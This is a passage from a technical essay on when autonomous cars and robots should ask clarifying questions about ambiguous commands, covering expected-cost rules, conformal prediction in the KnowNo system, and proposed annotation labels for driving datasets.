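In the sentence task, nobody meant a particular answer, so it makes sense to treat the range of reasonable answers as the truth. A passenger who says "him", however, means a particular man, even if most strangers would choose another. Aroyo and Welty's view of truth therefore fits a choice between equally good parking spaces much better than a choice between two people.

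### The cost of a wrong guess

Whether the car should ask depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Suppose a command has two readings, with probabilities of two thirds and one third. A wrong guess costs the passenger 60 seconds, because the car has to drive round the block, and a question costs 5 seconds. If the car acts on the more likely reading, the average cost is

⅓ × 60 = 20 seconds,

so it should ask. If the passenger would be happy with either place, acting costs nothing and a question wastes 5 seconds. The table applies this calculation to four situations in which the marks split two to one.

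| Situation | Average cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The passenger means one of two readings | 20 s | 5 s | Ask |
| The passenger means one of two readings but can correct the car in 10 seconds | 3.3 s | 5 s | Act |
| The passenger would accept either place | 0 s | 5 s | Act |
| The minority's marks are slips | 0 s | 5 s | Act |

In general, if the most likely reading has probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *L* and a question costs *c*, asking pays when

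(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

If a mistake wastes 60 seconds and a question takes 5, the car should ask unless it is at least 92% sure. This assumes that the answer always resolves the ambiguity. If some answers would still leave the car guessing, asking is worthwhile as long as more than a quarter of the questions resolve the ambiguity.

The car may also be unsure whether the passenger cares which place it chooses. If either place would do with probability *a*, acting without asking loses (1 − *a*) × 20 seconds on average, and asking saves time only when *a* is below 75%. Annotators' marks can help estimate the two thirds and the one third, but not *a*.

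Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, use the same principle to explain when people ask clarifying questions. They calculate the expected regret of the best available action *r*\*,

Σ *P*(*g*) × [maxᵣ *U*(*g*, *r*) − *U*(*g*, *r*\*)],

where the sum runs over the speaker's possible goals *g*, *P*(*g*) is the probability of a goal and *U*(*g*, *r*) is the value of action *r* under that goal. In the example with two readings, the expected regret is 20 seconds. It equals what an agent should be willing to pay for perfect information.

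In their first experiment, 125 people chose how to answer questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" Uncertainty about what the customer wanted made people more likely to ask, but only when the list of drinks was long. With a short list, they more often named every drink. Similarly, a car can sometimes avoid asking. If the two men stand close together, one parking space may be near enough to both.

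The second experiment, with 120 people, was closer to following a command. Participants imagined a friend asking them to get a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In other scenarios, a mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Across the scenarios, the rated likelihood of asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two possible actions instead of one, and did not rise further with three. It rose by only about 4.5 points when mistakes were more serious. People were also less inclined to ask "which" than "how" or "when", although "which" is the only kind of question the Uncertainty Resolving System can ask.

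The participants therefore responded much more to whether there was doubt than to how serious a mistake would be. A car that copied them might ask too many questions about choices that hardly matter.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that asks a question only when it expects the answer to improve the result enough to justify asking. In a household planning task, it satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model trained to ask questions, and it asked five times fewer questions. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, it often made sense not to ask. A car that displays where it intends to stop lets the passenger correct it in the same way, provided they do so before the car has passed the place they meant.

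The burden of a question also depends on when the car asks it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that keep working while they wait for an answer. A car that asks 200 metres before it reaches the two men may lose no time, though the question still takes some of the passenger's attention.

The calculation also shows why a car should not confirm every request. The simulated taxi of Braoui and colleagues misunderstood one request in 33 but asked for confirmation every time. If each mistake wastes 60 seconds, acting without confirmation would waste an average of 1.8 seconds per request, less than the 5 seconds a question takes.

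### Disagreement without doubt

Annotators who disagree may each find the command clear, in which case none of them would have asked a question. For example, one annotator sees a man waving and takes "him" to mean that man without considering anyone else, while another assumes it means the nearest man.

Chew and colleagues found a pattern like this when they reanalysed the VariErr labels. On ambiguous sentence pairs, the odds that an annotator's label differed from the consensus were nine times as high as on other pairs, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own answer were about a third lower. The lower rate of self-rejection is more informative than the ninefold difference, which is partly built in because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves.

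Annotators can also agree when they are unsure. Three annotators may all choose the nearer man because they have to choose someone, although each would rather have asked, and nothing in the dataset records their doubt.

Even a large sample of marks shows only what strangers think the passenger meant. The worked example assumed that the shares of two thirds and one third were also the probabilities of what the passenger wanted. But the passenger may have seen Joe wave before the recorded moment or talked about him earlier in the ride. If two thirds of strangers choose the nearer man but only 10% of passengers who say these words mean him, the car loses an average of 54 seconds by following the majority, instead of 20.

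Researchers could measure this gap for objects, because Talk2Car records which one each writer meant, but not for destinations, which the writers never marked.

### Conformal prediction in "Robots That Ask For Help"

The cost rule needs trustworthy probabilities. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. The paper's system, KnowNo, decides when a robot should ask a person for help.

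Given an instruction, KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "put the metal bowl in the microwave". The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the language model then gives each of the five a probability.

The system sets a threshold for these probabilities using a calibration set of 400 scenarios with known right answers. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, so a high score means a poor prediction. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 341st (401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up). If this score is *q*, the set for a new instruction contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. With *q* = 0.8, for example, it contains every option with a probability of at least 20%.

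The method works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration scenarios. Its score has 401 possible positions, so the chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is at least

341/401 = 85.04%.

Whenever this happens, the right answer is in the set. The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gets a lower threshold and larger sets, so the robot asks more often.

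If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose. If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses the right plan at least 85% of the time. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming that the person always answers correctly, an assumption also made in the tests of the Uncertainty Resolving System.

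The basic guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. The guarantee is still an average over instructions, so a robot could meet the target by succeeding on nearly all clear instructions while doing much worse on ambiguous ones.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores a calibration example by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. The researchers tested this version on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's tastes, with information about only some of them. They tested the single-step version with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler method that adds up the model's probabilities until the total exceeds a threshold.

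| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues adjusted the simpler method to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation, so the two methods' question rates can be compared. KnowNo's question rate in the kitchen trials was 14 percentage points lower, but it still asked in two thirds of them. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters regardless of their content, the question rate rose to 86%. The difference between correct plans and completed tasks comes from the robot's movements, which the guarantee does not cover.

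KnowNo works from a text description of the scene, and the guarantee assumes that this description is correct, which limits its use for driving.

Later tests found that KnowNo asks many needless questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) ran it with GPT-4 on 200 kitchen tasks that emphasised safety. With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo succeeded in 84.5% of tasks. It asked for help in 77.5% of all tasks and in 51.3% of those with unambiguous instructions. The paper's own system retrieves three similar tasks with written explanations before it rates the options. With conformal prediction, it succeeded in 87.5% of tasks and asked about only 6.4% of the unambiguous ones.

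Their best results came from dropping conformal prediction and having GPT-4 list the valid options directly. This version succeeded in 96.5% of tasks and asked no questions about unambiguous instructions, but it has no statistical guarantee.

Researchers have continued to look for better thresholds. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also warns that overly large sets make a robot ask too often, and has a model judge the options in light of a possible user intention. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calibrates the threshold on complete attempts at a task, because one uncertain step can affect everything that follows.

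### When either option will do

KnowNo's kitchen tasks include both latitude and ambiguity. For "Bring me a cola", the person would accept either Coke or Pepsi. For "Put the Coke in the drawer", there are two drawers and the person means one of them. In either case, if the model gives each option a probability of about 48% and the threshold is 20%, both options enter the prediction set and the robot asks, although only the question about the drawer is useful.

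Ren and colleagues extend their guarantee to instructions with several acceptable options. During calibration, they use the acceptable option that the model rated most probable. The prediction set for a new instruction then contains at least one acceptable option with the guaranteed probability. This makes the success rate meaningful, but the robot still asks whenever the set contains more than one option.

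For tasks with several steps, the extended guarantee holds only if the person chooses the acceptable option that the model ranked highest. The researchers therefore list the options in ranked order and ask the person to take the first acceptable one. Someone who would be equally happy with Coke or Pepsi still has to answer the question, and has to pick whichever is listed first.

By a rough estimate, more than a third of the robot's questions in the kitchen trials were unnecessary. The researchers drew instructions evenly from seven types. Two types are unambiguous, and for two more, any of several options would do, so four sevenths of the instructions (57%) need no question. The robot asked in 67% of trials. Even if it asked about every instruction of the other three types, these would account for only 43 percentage points, leaving at least 24 points of unnecessary questions. This assumes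 that the trials followed the stated mix.

Liang and colleagues measure needless questions more carefully, but only for unambiguous instructions. They write that a good system should ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous, and their robot asks whenever several valid options remain, so they probably wouldn't count a question about Coke or Pepsi as needless. They acknowledge that their version of conformal prediction treats the options as mutually exclusive. When they tried a version that allows several correct options, it produced very large prediction sets.

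Calibrating on majority votes causes the opposite problem. Suppose every command in a dataset divides people two to one, and the calibration set keeps only the majority's answer. A prediction set containing only that answer always includes the recorded label, so the method appears to be right every time, even though a third of the people wanted something else. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) demonstrates this effect on artificial data and proposes calibrating on several labels per item. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) does the same where several labels are available. For Talk2Car-Destination, this would mean calibrating on all three marks. The guarantee would then cover the places that annotators choose, which may not include the one the passenger wants.

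A set of plausible answers does not determine what to do with it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes this point about human experts who receive such sets, and it applies equally to a car. Even counting the possible destinations is difficult, because a free stretch of kerb contains countless stopping points, which the car would first have to group into places.

A better rule would separate what the passenger might mean from what would satisfy them. Conformal prediction could select a set of plausible intentions, each with its own list of acceptable outcomes. The car would act if at least one outcome appeared on every list, and ask otherwise. In the cola example, both drinks satisfy the only intention, so the robot would act. In the drawer example, the two intentions share no acceptable outcome, so it would ask. If the set contains the true intention at least 85%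 of the time, the chosen outcome is acceptable at least that often, provided the lists are right and people answer correctly. Calibrating and testing such a system would require data on what speakers meant and what they would have accepted.

### Labels that would separate the cases

Driving datasets could provide this information by adding three labels: the speaker's own destination, whether each annotator accepts the others' marks, and whether the annotator would have asked a question.

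The person who writes a command should mark a destination immediately afterwards, before seeing anyone else's. Ren and colleagues imagine something similar for home robots, with users stating their true intentions while the robot collects calibration data. Someone who says "park near him" may not have an exact space in mind, so the speaker should also look at the annotators' marks later and say which would have been fine. These answers would provide the missing estimate of *a*, the probability that either place would do.

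The annotators should not see a box around the intended object. They should first say whether they would have asked the passenger anything and, if so, write down the question. They have to do this before seeing other people's marks, which might reveal a possibility they had overlooked. The in-car benchmark of Afroze and colleagues is a useful model because it distinguishes requests that need clarification from clear requests that need confirmation for reasons such as safety or privacy. Annotators would then mark a destination and note which person and manoeuvre they had in mind.

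In a second round some weeks later, the annotators would judge all the marks, including their own, without seeing who made them. They should say whether each mark would satisfy the passenger as they themselves understood the command and, separately, whether a passenger could have meant it. Asking only whether a mark is "reasonable" would not distinguish ambiguity from latitude, because an annotator who chose the nearer man may also consider the other man a sensible interpretation.

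| Reason a mark differs | Does its author still accept it? | Would it satisfy the passenger as the others understood the command? | Could a passenger have meant it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | No | No | No |
| Latitude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Different reading | Yes | No | Yes |

Real answers will be less clear-cut. In the newspaper example from VariErr, two annotators accepted an explanation that its own author had rejected. An annotator can also mark a good parking space by mistake.

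Whether annotators would have asked a question is not enough to decide whether the car should ask one. The car should still ask if no annotator would have, but the speaker often wanted a different place from the one most annotators chose. If many annotators would have asked but the speaker accepts every mark, the question is not worth the passenger's time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) builds a similar test into its benchmark of clarifying questions, which excludes names with one overwhelmingly likely meaning and cases where the answer would be the same under each interpretation.

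*EgoIntent* (2026), which examines predictions of what a person will do next, already separates some of these cases. Of its 320 items, 38.1% had a single stable answer, 32.8% had several plausible answers, and 29.1% were not reliably predictable by a majority of people. For driving commands, the group with several plausible answers needs to be split further, into commands where any of those answers would satisfy the passenger and commands where the right answer depends on what the passenger meant.

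The judgements could also show whether disagreement comes from the commands or from the people. Chew and colleagues propose a statistical model of who accepts whose answers. If acceptance varies mainly between commands, some commands are difficult for everyone, and it would make sense for a car to ask about those. If it varies mainly between annotators, or certain pairs of annotators consistently accept each other's answers, people have stable differences in interpretation. It would then make sense for the car to learn a regular passenger's habits, such as whether "park" includes stopping briefly in the traffic lane, so that it doesn't have to ask every time.

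The second round would be practical for a test set the size of Talk2Car-Destination's, which has 2,439 commands. Three annotators and a speaker make four marks per command. Each annotator answers two questions about every mark, and the speaker answers one about each annotator's mark, for a total of 27 answers per command. If each answer takes 7 seconds, the time Sun and colleagues' annotators needed to compare two paths, the round would take about 128 hours. The researchers would also have to collect new commands, because the original writers wrote theirs in 2019 and are unlikely to remember where they imagined the car would stop.
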